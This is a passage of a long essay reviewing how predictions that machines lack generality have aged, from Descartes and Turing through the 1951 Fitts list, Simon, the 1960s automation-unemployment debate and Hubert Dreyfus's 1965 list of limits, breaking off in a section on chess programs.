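# How arguments that machines lack generality have aged as predictions

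## What does it mean to say that a machine lacks generality?

Generality, in writing about artificial intelligence, is the ability of one system to handle many different tasks, including tasks its makers did not have in mind. A pocket calculator has almost none of it and an ordinary adult has a great deal. Since the first electronic computers, philosophers, economists and engineers have argued that machines lack generality, or something close to it such as flexibility or common sense, and that certain kinds of work will therefore still need people. Such an argument, called a generality argument here, makes a claim about the future, so one can check later how accurate it was.

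Going back to old arguments that machines lack generality is awkward because the claim has more than one meaning, and the oldest clear version already mixes them.

### Descartes's universal instrument

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), the French philosopher René Descartes proposed two ways to tell a person from a machine that looked and moved like one. The first was to talk to it. Descartes could imagine a machine that utters words, and even one that cries out when somebody touches it in a particular spot, but not one that arranges its words to give a fitting answer to whatever people say to it, as even the dullest human being can. The second was to watch how it acts. He accepted that machines might do some things as well as people, or better, but he thought they would fail at others, and that those failures would show they were machines.

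Descartes gives a counting argument. He calls human reason "a universal instrument which can be used in all kinds of situations", in the translation quoted in *Descartes' influence on Turing* (Abramson, 2011). A machine's organs, however, need a particular arrangement for each action. Life contains far more situations than anyone could build arrangements for, so he concludes that it is "for all practical purposes impossible" for a machine to act in all of them the way reason lets people act.

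The argument depends on a view of machines that rules out learning. As Abramson reads him, Descartes thought that a machine always gives the same response to the same stimulus and that, once built, it can behave properly in only a fixed, finite number of circumstances.

Descartes did not claim to have a proof. Other translations have "morally impossible", and elsewhere he explained moral certainty as certainty good enough for ordinary life. People who have never been to Rome, for example, do not doubt that it is a town in Italy, even though everyone who told them so might have been lying. Abramson therefore takes the phrase to mean "not absolutely impossible". This makes the claim a very confident prediction with no date. In 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was still quoting it in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* to support his own case against digital computers.

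### Turing's replies

The British mathematician Alan Turing almost certainly knew the passage. In an archive at Cambridge, Abramson found Turing's copy of a 1949 lecture by the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who paraphrased with approval Descartes's claim that no machine could have enough "diversity" to act in all the occurrences of life. A pencil line beside the paraphrase is so heavy that the dent goes through five pages.

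A year later, Turing (1950) collected things that people said no machine would ever do. His list, in the section "Arguments from Various Disabilities" of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, includes being kind, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, and having "as much diversity of behaviour as a man". The last item is close enough to Jefferson's wording that Turing was probably answering Descartes.

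Turing thought that claims about what machines cannot do came from unconscious induction. People have seen thousands of machines, each made for a very limited purpose and useless for a slightly different one, and they conclude that machines have to be like that. Turing compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. The criticism is fair, but it shows only that the sceptic's conclusion lacks support. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his own view.

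Turing's technical point was what he called universality. A digital computer holds its instructions in memory, and a programmer who changes them gets, in effect, a different machine. Given enough storage and speed, one computer can imitate any machine that moves between distinct states. It needs a separate program for each action instead of the separate organ Descartes described, so nobody has to build new hardware, but somebody still has to write the programs. A laptop that only ever runs payroll software is universal in Turing's sense, but it lacks generality because it only does payroll.

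The counting problem then becomes a problem of programmers' time, and Turing estimated how much would be needed. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at that rate for fifty years would write roughly a billion digits, which he thought might be enough for a machine to pass as human in conversation. He wanted a faster method, and suggested writing a simple program like a child's mind and then teaching it. In hindsight this looks like the better answer to Descartes, since a machine that learns is not limited to the responses its makers gave it.

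Turing's remark about storage has aged less well. The complaint about diversity, he wrote, "is just a way of saying that it cannot have much storage capacity". He measured storage capacity as the logarithm, to base two, of the number of states a machine can be in:

C = log₂ N

A wheel with three positions has a capacity of about 1.6. The Manchester computer that Turing worked with had a capacity of about 165,000, which means about 2 to the power 165,000 possible states. A machine with few states cannot do many different things, but having many states does not make a machine general. A huge store full of random digits allows an astronomical number of different behaviours, none of them useful, whereas Descartes had asked for behaviour that fits the situation.

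Turing guessed that a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage, or 125 megabytes, to hold a conversation. Home computers had many times that by 2000, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* recounts that the programs entered in an annual conversation contest in those years were easy to identify as machines.

One version of Descartes's count is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Drew McDermott's calculation that a table holding a ready-made reply for every possible turn in a conversation of fifty exchanges would need about 10 to the power 22,278 entries, which would not fit in the observable universe. Nobody will ever build a machine that converses well by giving it a separate arrangement for each situation. Descartes's mistake was to suppose that a machine could work in no other way.

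### Three things the word can mean

Researchers disagree about how to grade generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues sorted systems into two classes in 2023, narrow and general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) objects to the two-way split and proposes five levels. At the highest level, a system can do every cognitive task that humans can.

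*Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) offers a more practical way to recognize a narrow system, meaning one built or trained for a single task or a small family of tasks. If the context changes a little, a person usually has to reprogram the system. The paper treats generality as a matter of degree even in humans, who have more of it than other animals but are unlikely to have the maximum. On that view, a claim that a machine lacks generality is incomplete unless it specifies the task for which the machine lacks it.

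All of these definitions concern one machine doing many tasks, and "generality" has that meaning in the rest of this report. A familiar example now is a chatbot that can both draft a letter to a landlord and fix a spreadsheet formula.

People also say "machines can do all sorts of things" when they mean that many machines cover many tasks between them. For example, a kettle, a toaster and a dishwasher handle several kitchen jobs, though each does only one. If the question is how much housework is left for people, a collection of narrow machines can matter as much as one general machine.

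Even a machine with only one task may have to cope with surprises within it. A supermarket's self-service till only has to take payment for goods, but it still needs an attendant to deal with torn barcodes and customers who change their minds. Turing gave the example of a rule that tells people to stop at a red light and go at a green one. If a fault makes both light up together, one might decide that stopping is safest, but that decision may lead to some further difficulty. He agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every such situation, but he denied that this shows people are not machines, because the laws that govern how a body behaves differ from the rules a person consciously follows.

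Descartes's phrase "all the contingencies of life" covers both new tasks and surprises within a task. A prediction that a job is safe from automation because it is varied may be wrong if a dozen narrow machines can divide up the work. The unexpected things that happen in a job are a stronger argument that it is safe, since each machine may still meet them in its own part of the work.

### The argument in three premises

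A generality argument needs three premises to reach its conclusion that a task will stay human:

- The *limit premise*: present machines lack generality.
- The *need premise*: nobody can do the task without generality.
- The *timing premise*: machines will not gain generality before a given date, or ever.

If all three claims are true, only humans will do the task until the date. A forecaster can try to estimate the probability of this by multiplying their probabilities. Any one claim can be false while the others are true.

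The need premise fails when a narrow system does the task. AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Go allows more variations than there are atoms in the universe, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note, so no machine could win by looking up a stored answer to each position. People could naturally have concluded from this that a strong player needs all-round intelligence. A critic who called AlphaGo narrow was right, but its narrowness didn't stop it from outplaying humans.

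The timing premise fails when general systems arrive earlier than predicted. *Generative AI vs. AGI* observed in 2023 that, until very recently, every AI system in practical use was plainly narrow. A forecaster in 2015 might have said the same, and added that answering questions on any subject requires generality and that no machine would do it before 2060. The first claim would have been accurate and the second at least reasonable. The date would have been wrong by decades, because large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and usable for many tasks, were only a few years away.

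The limit premise can also be wrong, though it looks the safest because it concerns machines that already exist. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing granted that her evidence gave her no reason to think otherwise. But the Engine's design was for a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, and the right program, it could have imitated any digital machine that did originate things. Lovelace was writing about originality, but anyone who judges a new machine's range by what people have so far got it to do can make the same mistake.

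A false premise removes the support for a conclusion, but the conclusion can be true anyway, because machines may still be unable to do the task for some reason the writer never thought of.

### How to score a prediction

Because of that possibility, "right" and "wrong" are not enough verdicts. Suppose someone wrote in 1960 that no machine could run a hotel reception desk before 2000, because guests ask for all sorts of things and machines are inflexible. The table gives four verdicts on this prediction, with an imaginary outcome for each.

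| Verdict | When a prediction earns it | The reception desk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held | Machines could not do the task by the date, and lack of generality was the reason | Machines hand out keys in 2000 but are no help to a guest who has lost a passport |
| Failed | A machine did the task before the date | A machine runs the desk in 1990, whether or not it can do anything else |
| Right outcome for a different reason | Machines could not do the task by the date, but something other than generality stopped them | Machines deal with any request in writing but cannot make out speech in a noisy lobby |
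| Cannot be scored | The claim is too vague for anyone to say what would count against it | The writer said only that no machine would "really" replace a good receptionist |

A prediction that machines will never do something needs to be judged separately, because a single machine can refute it but nothing can confirm it. At best, we can say that it has held so far. Descartes's claim about conversation has failed, because large language models give fitting answers to nearly anything a person types, and do it better than the dullest of men. His claim about acting in every situation of life has held so far.

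Predictions about what a machine can do should also be judged separately from predictions about what people will adopt. Suppose the machine of 1990 runs the desk perfectly, but hotels don't use it because guests prefer a human receptionist. Then "no machine will be able to run the desk" is false, while "hotels will still employ receptionists in 2000" is true for a reason unrelated to machines' inflexibility.

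Turing made two predictions in the same paragraph, one about what machines could do and the other about how people would talk about them. His test was a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years it would be possible to program a computer so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of getting it right after five minutes. He also expected that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most commentators consider the prediction about the game wrong for 2000, but it is plausible that in many quarters the way people talked had changed much as he expected.

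Even Turing's forecast about the imitation game, which has a number and a rough date, is open to dispute because he did not say how many trials would settle it. In 2014 a program named Eugene Goostman fooled 33 per cent of the judges at one event, which is enough to meet Turing's figure, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the result because the trial was too small to show how an average interrogator would do.

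When forecasters state probabilities, we can also judge their calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80 per cent of the events they give an 80 per cent chance should happen. A single outcome provides very little evidence about calibration, so judging it takes many predictions that can be scored.

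## What did the postwar automation debate say only people could do?

After the Second World War, what machines could not do became a practical question for engineers deciding which jobs to leave to people and for politicians deciding whether to prepare for mass unemployment. Many people answered that machines lacked flexibility, and several of the answers were specific enough to check.

### The Fitts list

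The best-known answer comes from *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Frick and colleagues, 1951). Ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University wrote it for a US government board that wanted advice on the future air traffic control system, including what people should do in it. The report compares people with "present-day machines" in eleven statements, which engineers now call the Fitts list.

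Five of the statements favour machines. Machines react faster and apply force more smoothly, do repetitive work, hold information briefly and then erase it completely, deduce and calculate better, and do more things at once. Few people would argue with any of that today. The other six favour people, and the report gives reasons for them:

- *Detecting faint light or sound.* The eye can see a match flare 15 miles away on a dark night, and at low energies the ear was far more efficient than any microphone of the time.
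- *Perceiving patterns.* People recognize their own car from different angles, in different light and under different amounts of dust. Engineers had built nothing so versatile.
- *Improvising and using flexible procedures.* A machine tries only as many kinds of solution as its designer planned for, while people faced with a hard problem may try many.
- *Storing a lot for a long time and recalling the relevant part.* Machines had memories, but not ones that were much good at finding what a unique problem called for.
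- *Reasoning inductively*, which means getting from masses of data to a new principle. Nobody had built a machine that could do it.
- *Exercising judgment.* An experienced controller can meet an emergency unlike any earlier one and draw on similar cases, including some they have only heard about.

Fitts and his colleagues concluded from the claim about improvising that people should probably keep an important role in systems where flexibility matters.

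More than sixty years later, de Winter and Hancock (2015), in *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, asked 249 engineering master's students and 2,948 people from 103 countries, recruited through a crowdsourcing service, to vote on all eleven statements. The voters thought that machines had overtaken people at detection, perception and long-term memory, but not at improvisation, induction or judgment. The votes are weak evidence about the machines themselves, but they show what a lot of people, many of them technically trained, thought people still did better than machines a few years before chatbots became common.

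| Better done by people in 1951 | Better done by, according to voters in 2015 | In 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting faint signals | Machines | Machines; instruments can count single particles of light |
| Perceiving patterns | Machines | Machines for many tasks, such as recognizing faces |
| Improvising | People | Machines improvise well in text and computer code, and much less well with physical objects |
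| Long-term storage and recall | Machines | Machines, though language models sometimes invent what they seem to recall |
| Inductive reasoning | People | Machines find patterns in data that people miss, and help to produce new science |
| Judgment | People | Disputed, because nobody has agreed on how to measure it |

Fitts and colleagues illustrated human flexibility in their 1951 report by inviting readers to think of all the other ways to make the point of their paragraph on flexibility. A chatbot can now write twenty such versions in a few seconds. Nobody built those versions into it, so neither the limit that Fitts and colleagues described nor their reason for it still holds, at least for work done in words.

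A small test of perception comes from Fitts's own field. In 1949 Walter Grether, later one of the report's ten authors, measured how often 176 people misread nine designs of instrument dial. de Winter and Eisma (2025), in *Ergonomics and human factors*, showed pictures of the same dials to a general-purpose model that handles both images and text, and asked it to score them on eight statements. Its scores correlated strongly with the human error rates and reading times from 1949. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 1949 study is a classic and the model may have picked up its findings from text. Still, the model produced a usable answer even though nobody had built it to judge dials.

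Judgment, which the report calls a "nebulous ability", is the one item that cannot be scored. Language models routinely exercise judgment in the sense of drawing on similar cases to deal with a new one, as in the example of the controller. But if judgment means being someone whose decision others are willing to rely on in an emergency, most people would still choose the controller.

The Fitts list was modest as a prediction. Fitts and his colleagues limited their claims to the machines of 1951 and wrote that they could not foresee what machines people would build later. In the terms used earlier, they stated a limit premise without a timing premise, and the limit premise was accurate. Later engineers were less careful. De Winter and Dodou (2011) report in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that many treated the list as a kind of gospel, while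 critics attacked it for assuming that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses. Fitts wrote in 1962 that making a list had been a trap, and that when engineers cannot build a machine that matches people at a task, it only shows how little psychologists know about how people do it.

The report's one real forecast was that people would have intensive duties in air traffic control "for a good many years to come". That has held, since human controllers still direct aircraft in 2026. It is harder to tell whether it held for the right reason. Machines may still be too inflexible for the job, or regulators and passengers may be unwilling to let machines do it.

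Fitts and colleagues also noticed a problem with keeping people in a system for their flexibility. A person can improvise in an emergency only if they know what was happening just before it, but people who spend hours watching a machine get bored and sometimes fall asleep. So the group recommended giving people active work and having machines monitor them.

Its example of flexibility under pressure is the telephone exchange. In disasters, automatic exchanges had broken down completely under the load, and informed opinion was that human operators would have got at least some calls through. The authors were not sure how far this generalized. Even if operators did cope better with disasters, that did not save their jobs, because telephone companies wanted a cheap way to connect millions of ordinary calls, and a narrow machine could do that.

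### Simon on brains, hands and legs

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, believed far more in machines than Fitts did but produced a similar list. In 1960 the editors of a book asked him whether machines would manage the corporation of the future, which he took to mean 1985. Langlois (2002) quotes his reply at length in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. He said machines had already taken over the supply of power and many simple, repetitive sequences of looking, deciding and handling. People kept their greatest advantage in three things: the brain as "a flexible general-purpose problem-solving device", the flexible use of the senses and hands, and legs that could carry all this over rough ground as well as smooth.

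Simon did not think these advantages came from a lasting limit on machines. He expected that in much less than twenty-five years machines would be technically able to replace people in every function in an organization. He thought people would still have work because of comparative advantage, the principle that each worker should do what they are *relatively* best at. In his example, computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. An hour of computer time saves a thousand hours of bookkeeping or a hundred of dictation, so a sensible firm uses its computers for bookkeeping and keeps hiring stenographers, although the computer is better at both jobs.

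This works as long as computer time is scarce. If firms can buy unlimited computer time at $50 an hour, and a computer does a hundred hours of dictation in that hour, no firm will pay a stenographer more than 50 cents an hour. The useful work that comparative advantage can guarantee people may therefore not pay a living wage.

Simon also predicted which human advantage machines would overcome first. He wrote that it would be surprising if machines did not match the brain's problem solving within ten years, and that "we are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs". His date was badly wrong, since nothing of the kind had happened by 1970, but the order he predicted looks right in 2026. Language models solve many problems that used to need an educated person, while a machine that can walk into any house and do a plumber's work is still some way off.

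Simon's forecast about jobs was more accurate than his dates. In *The New Division of Labor*, Levy and Murnane (2004) write that he would have won any prize for predicting how computers would affect work. He had expected computers to change the mix of jobs rather than cause mass unemployment, with less blue-collar and clerical work and more face-to-face work with people. In 1970 more than half of employed American adults had blue-collar or clerical jobs, and by the time Levy and Murnane wrote, less than 40 per cent did.

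Langlois likewise concludes that the 1960 predictions "hold up remarkably well". That is fair to Simon's predictions about jobs but generous to the essay as a whole. In 1985 people still did most of the flexible work, as Simon had expected, but they did it because machines could not. Simon had expected machines to be capable of it and firms to have better uses for them. By the standard set out earlier, he predicted the right outcome, but it came about for a different reason. Langlois would probably not accept this distinction, since he thinks the language of "prediction" and "duplication" hides the economics.

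### Why build a general machine at all?

Langlois expects machines to stay specialized even if artificial intelligence turns out to have no limits, because specialized machines are usually the better buy.

The argument starts from Simon's remark that a machine can be made to work in an unpredictable environment either by making the machine adaptable or by simplifying the environment. The first explorers of the American West walked, because legs can deal with almost any ground. Once enough people wanted to make the trip, railway companies laid tracks, and locomotives that could run only on those tracks carried people much faster. An assembly line also simplifies the environment. It runs quickly because square pegs always arrive at square holes, but somebody flexible has to be on hand in case something unexpected arrives, which Langlois describes as "a whale or a bowl of petunias".

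Simplifying the environment costs money, so it pays only when the same task is repeated many times. Langlois therefore expects machines to take over wherever production runs are long, and people to keep the odd jobs, repairs and anything unexpected. He allows that machines can handle variety chosen from a list, such as the processor and memory options on a Dell computer, but not a request that isn't on the list.

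Levy and Murnane describe a service call in which the need premise failed without any progress towards generality. In 2003 a technician came to repair an ice-maker with a work order that gave the customer's address only as "HOUSE". Speech recognition software had taken the call, though the technician blamed a new call centre in Costa Rica. The software read out menus for the customer to choose from, and it could not yet recognize a street address. It was far less flexible than the operator who would have taken the call in 1990, but it could steer callers into giving answers it recognized, and that was enough to get the technician to the right house.

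Langlois's argument still describes most of the physical work in factories and warehouses, but it has aged badly for office work. Langlois assumed that a general machine would be much more expensive than a narrow one. A large language model is very expensive to train, but that cost is spread over every task anyone gives it, and the trained model can summarize a contract or answer a complaint for very little. A firm with an odd job too small to justify a special program can now describe it in a sentence and have the general system do it. Short production runs used to protect human work, but for work done on a screen they are now one of the best reasons to buy a general machine.

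Langlois remarked that Dell's ordering system won't ask about your grandchildren, and that nobody should want it to. Customer service chatbots now can, and sometimes do. Their makers started from a general model because it was the cheapest way to get a system that understands what customers type, and the ability to make small talk came with it.

### Informed opinion in 1964

Langlois wrote with forty years of hindsight. Gilbert Burck's long article in the business magazine *Fortune*, *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964), shows what well-informed people thought at the time. Burck surveyed the views of artificial intelligence researchers and found that they disagreed about what they had already done as well as about what they would do.

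John Kelly of Bell Laboratories and Oliver Selfridge of MIT, who disagreed about almost everything else, agreed that the most controversial question was whether a machine could ever form concepts and generalize as people do. Some researchers thought no machine ever would, and others thought the problem was nearly solved. Burck's summary, that there had been relatively little progress, was accurate. Those who thought the problem was nearly solved were wrong by decades, and those who said "never" now look wrong too.

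On creativity, Burck asked how anyone would program a computer to write as well as Shakespeare. The programmer would have to decide exactly what makes Shakespeare so good and then write all of it down as rules. Burck guessed that the program would be several times as long as Shakespeare's works and might take more talent than Shakespeare had. This conclusion follows if a programmer has to supply every rule, and Burck was sure that was the case. He wrote that a computer needs instructions about how to do a thing as well as what to do. Descartes had made the same assumption about machines and their organs.

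Burck's own article contained evidence against it. Arthur Samuel, a consultant at IBM, had written a program that learned draughts from experience and now consistently beat him. The Perceptron, a machine built by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, got better at recognizing letters by strengthening connections that had led to correct answers. Language models are distant descendants of that machine. They write passable sonnets, though not as good as Shakespeare's, without having been told what makes a sonnet good.

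Samuel insisted that a computer could do nothing until someone had shown it how, so people would have to understand intelligence better before they could program it. But he also thought that in "twenty years or so" businessmen might discuss tasks and problems with computers almost as they did with other employees. Twenty years later, in 1984, office computers ran spreadsheets but couldn't discuss work with anyone. The forecast came true in the 2020s, about forty years late and without the understanding he thought it required. Researchers still can't explain in any detail how a language model arrives at most of its answers.

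He was even more doubtful about copying the brain, and said that building a reasonable facsimile was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night. Burck supported this with an estimate that duplicating the brain would cost more than a quintillion dollars, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. The numbers elsewhere in the article don't support that estimate. At those prices, ten billion cells with an average of a hundred connections each would cost about $10 billion, and even ten thousand connections each would cost only about $1 trillion. Whoever made the estimate may have used other counts, but on these counts it is at least a million times too high.

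The psychologist Ulric Neisser raised the objection closest to Descartes's. He wrote that people can count on a computer only in the situations its programmer anticipated, whereas a human decision maker is supposed to do the right thing even in unexpected circumstances. He thought the difference came from motives. People pursue many aims at once, and they have feelings and a history of growing up. No existing or proposed program had any of these, and Neisser doubted that anyone would soon find a way to add them.

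Neisser's point has failed as a claim about what computers can do. Chatbots usually give sensible answers, even though nobody at an AI company anticipated most of the questions people ask them. His point is still a reasonable worry about whether people can rely on computers. A system that handles nineteen unexpected situations well and the twentieth absurdly is flexible, but a hospital or an army might not want to rely on it.

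### The dispute over mass unemployment

Burck had little patience with what he called "offbeat groups" who thought that computers would cause intolerable unemployment. He named one, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, which had sent President Lyndon Johnson a fourteen-page memorandum on March 22, 1964. The signers included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. Levy and Murnane quote the central passage, in which the committee claimed that the computer and the self-regulating machine together had almost unlimited productive capacity and needed less and less human labour. The committee called this "cybernation".

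The committee rejected the premise that there was a limit to what machines could do, or at least expected it to stop being true soon. Charles Silberman replied in *Fortune* in January 1965 that machines were nowhere near that good. He wrote that ten years after computers came into use, "no fully automated process exists for any major industry in the U ...", and that there was no prospect of one in the immediate future.

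The sociologist Daniel Bell quoted this in The New York Review of Books in August 1965 and added figures from a Labor Department study of thirty-six large industries that accounted for almost half of civilian employment. According to Bell, the study found no likelihood of "computerization" over the next ten years in sixteen of them. Six more could use computers only in their offices. The other fourteen could use computers to control production, and eight of those, including oil refining and electric power, were already highly mechanized.

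Donald Michael, whose book on the coming decades Bell had criticized, replied in The New York Review of Books that November. People who knew the Labor Department study were mystified when he asked about it, and told him that it was not a study of the effects of automation and did not contain the kind of data Bell described. Michael also argued that no honest study could say that an industry could use computers *only* in its offices, because nobody could predict how competition and new techniques would change things. He was clearly right about that in the long run, since it would be hard to find a large industry today that keeps computers out of production.

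Michael also objected to Silberman's test. He wrote that no serious student of the subject had said full automation was coming soon to most of industry, and that unemployment would become desperate long before industry got there. This is a good point about how to score such arguments. "No industry is fully automated" was true in 1965 and would be true of most industries now, but it is very weak evidence of how many people they employ, since an industry can lose nine workers in ten without being fully automated.

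### Did inflexible machines save the jobs?

Mass unemployment did not come. Bell's explanation of high unemployment was about spending and slow growth, and it hardly mentioned what machines can do. He calculated in The New York Review of Books that if workers produce 3 per cent more each year, an economy with a labour force of 70 million must add about two million jobs a year to keep up, and about another million and a half for young people entering the labour force. That required output to grow by an estimated 4.5 per cent a year, which it had done in only three of the previous eight years.

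He also doubted that anything unusual was happening to technology. Output per hour had risen by about 2 per cent a year from 1909 to 1947 and by about 3 per cent since, but the fastest gains were in farming. In manufacturing, where automation was supposed to be happening, the figure was only 2.5 per cent.

Bell's best evidence was the federal government, which he thought had used automation more than any industry. A survey of ten agencies with 1,325,000 employees found that computers had displaced 1,628 people in three years. Most of them moved to another post at the same level, and no more than 2 per cent, or about thirty people, lost their jobs. The government could find them other posts because it was growing, whereas the coal industry shed hundreds of thousands of jobs as customers switched to oil and gas.

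A national commission on automation, set up by Congress and including Bell, came to much the same conclusion in 1966. It blamed the unemployment of the previous years mainly on weak growth in demand. Unemployment was already falling by then, and it averaged under 4 per cent from 1966 to 1969. If computers had made millions of people unemployable, extra spending should not have brought unemployment down so quickly. Michael had asked whether America could have full employment without a war, and those years are weak evidence that it could, because of the Vietnam War. But unemployment was about 4 per cent again in 2000, after a decade in which computers spread to nearly every office.

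Demand mattered a great deal, but it can't be the whole explanation. If machines in 1966 had been as flexible as people and cheaper, firms with more orders would have bought more machines rather than hired more people. Extra spending creates jobs for people only when there is work that machines cannot do, or cannot do cheaply, and for decades there was plenty of it. Levy and Murnane argue that the committee's mistake was to expect computers to take over all information processing because they had taken over some kinds.

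The inflexibility of machines is therefore part of the reason people in general kept working, but it did much less to protect anyone in a particular job. Twenty years before Levy and Murnane wrote, a person could make a good living deciding who should get a mortgage, which seems to need judgment. By 2004 computers did almost all of this work, though they could do little else. Of the forecasts made in the dispute, Michael's may have held up best. He had predicted that cybernation would "disrupt" the labour market, and pointed out that he had deliberately chosen that word over "unemploy". Levy and Murnane concluded that computers caused a major upheaval in work but no mass unemployment.

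The sceptics of 1965 were right about the next few decades, but machines in that period could do only a narrow range of tasks. When a computer took over the payroll, the clerk could move to work that no computer could do. We cannot infer from the postwar record how well such moves would go if the machine that took the first job could also learn the second.

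## How does Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 list of limits read now?

Fitts, Burck and most other writers of the period described what machines could not yet do but said little about why. Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT, had a theory. The RAND Corporation, a research organization in California, hired him to assess the work of Herbert Simon and his colleague Allen Newell. He concluded that people process information in three ways that digital computers cannot, and that most everyday tasks require these kinds of processing. In *Hubert Dreyfus*, Brey (2001) reports that Newell and Simon vigorously criticized his assessment and that RAND released it over their objections.

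Dreyfus drew all three premises of a generality argument from the theory: digital computers lack the three abilities, tasks such as translation need them, and digital computers will never acquire them.

### What Dreyfus thought computers leave out

One of the abilities is *fringe consciousness*, a background awareness of things that people never consider one by one. Dreyfus's main example is a chess player whose spoken thoughts Simon had quoted. The player first noticed that an enemy rook was undefended and then worked through possible moves. Dreyfus called the first step "zeroing in" and the second "counting out", and thought computers could do only the second.

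Simon's group supposed that the player had unconsciously counted out moves before noticing the rook. Dreyfus asked why, if unconscious counting is fast and accurate, the player would switch to slow, conscious counting before finding the best move. That is a good argument about people, and Newell and Simon themselves thought a player considers far fewer than 100 positions before a move.

People can also tell what is *essential* from what is *accidental*. When Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw wanted a program to plan solutions to logic problems, they first sorted the twelve permitted operations into eight that make large changes and four that make small ones. Dreyfus objected that the sorting was the part that took insight, and that people had done it before the program started. A second program could do the sorting only if it already had a way to tell what mattered, a third program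 would have to supply that, and so on without end.

The remaining ability is *tolerance of ambiguity*. "Stand near me" can mean "press up against me" to a child in a crowd and "stand a mile away" to a fellow scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Listeners make the phrase as precise as the occasion requires and leave the rest vague. Dreyfus thought a computer could not do this because each word is part of the context for the others, so the computer would have to fix the meaning of every word before it could fix the meaning of any.

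Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on artificial intelligence at MIT, had a short answer to this. By the same reasoning, Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, pointed out, nobody could solve these two equations:

x + y = 101
x − y = 99

Each unknown depends on the other, but the problem still has a solution, 100 and 1. Papert was right that mutual dependence does not make a problem impossible, but he had no method that worked for ordinary sentences, and he agreed that ambiguity was a serious practical problem.

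### The horse with an allergy

Dreyfus's best-known example is betting on horses. He wrote that a machine with data on each horse's age, jockey and past performance might do fairly well, perhaps better than the average tipster. But other facts sometimes decide a race, such as a horse's allergy to goldenrod or a fight the jockey has just had with the owner.

If the programmer has the machine check every fact that could matter, it will never finish, because there is no end to such facts. If the machine ignores most of them, it will sometimes miss the one that decides the race, and an intelligent person will do better. The machine also can't sample the neglected facts at random. That would work in chess, where the rules determine everything that can happen, but nobody can list every fact that could affect a horse race.

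Papert replied that people ignore things too. A gambler who has not heard about the fight also loses the bet, so "sometimes worse than an intelligent human" applies to every human gambler as well as every machine. He said Dreyfus had committed the "superhuman human fallacy" by comparing computers with a person who never overlooks anything.

That refutes the argument as Dreyfus stated it, but there is a better version. A gambler who hears about the fight sees at once that it matters, even if nobody told them to consider quarrels. No program could do that in 1965, and none could do it well for about fifty years afterwards, but language models now can. If told that the jockey and the owner came to blows this morning, a model will suggest that the jockey may not try very hard.

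By the 1990s, professional gamblers were making large profits at the Hong Kong races with statistical models that combined a limited list of facts about each horse with the public odds, which already reflected what other people knew, perhaps including who had quarrelled with whom. These models made money long before any machine could understand a quarrel, so the need premise was false for betting.

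### The table of four areas

Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas and named the kind of program that could handle each. The table below simplifies his scheme, and its last column shows where each area stands in 2026.

| Area | Activity | Kind of program Dreyfus thought possible | In 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Associationistic: meaning and context are irrelevant | Memory games, mazes, word-by-word translation | Decision tree or list search | Machines do all of it, as he expected |
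| Simple formal: explicit rules, manageable calculation | Noughts and crosses, draughts, routine proofs, reading a typed page | Algorithm or limited search | Machines do all of it, as he expected |
| Complex formal: explicit rules, too much to calculate | Chess and Go | Search that skips unpromising branches, with little success | Machines beat every human player |
| | Proving theorems in mathematics that no fixed procedure can settle | The same | Machines prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians |
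| | Finding complex patterns in noise | The same | Machines do better than people in many fields |
| Non-formal: meaning depends on a context nobody has spelled out | Riddles | None | Machines solve most riddles, including new ones |
| | Problems that somebody must first put into shape | None | Machines solve many on a screen, but are less reliable when the goal is vague |
| | Translating natural language | None | Machines translate well between major languages, though people still check work where mistakes are costly |
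| | Recognizing varied and distorted patterns | None | Machines do it routinely; phones recognize their owners with a new beard or in bad light |

Except for reading print, everything in the first two areas went as Dreyfus predicted, but these predictions carried little risk because programs could already do most of the tasks in 1965. He was too cautious about print, thinking that machines able to read ordinary books were far off and getting further away. Just over two years later, Papert wrote that several dozen kinds of print reader were on sale and that the remaining difficulty was making them cheaper than typists.

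Dreyfus meant the "None" in his table to cover anything a digital computer could ever do, but programs now exist for all four entries. He still has much of a case only on the untidy problems, because machines do better when somebody can check the answer than when part of the job is deciding what the question is.

If Dreyfus had said only that machines would do none of the things on his list before 2000, he would have been right about most of them, including riddles, good translation and most untidy problems. His reasons would also have been roughly right, because the programs of those decades did fail for lack of context.

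### Chess and Go

Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and Dreyfus pointed out that Newell, Shaw and Simon's program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. His claim about amateur chess was doubtful even in 1965, because by 1962 some MIT students had a program that, by their own estimate, played parts of games about as well as an inexperienced amateur.

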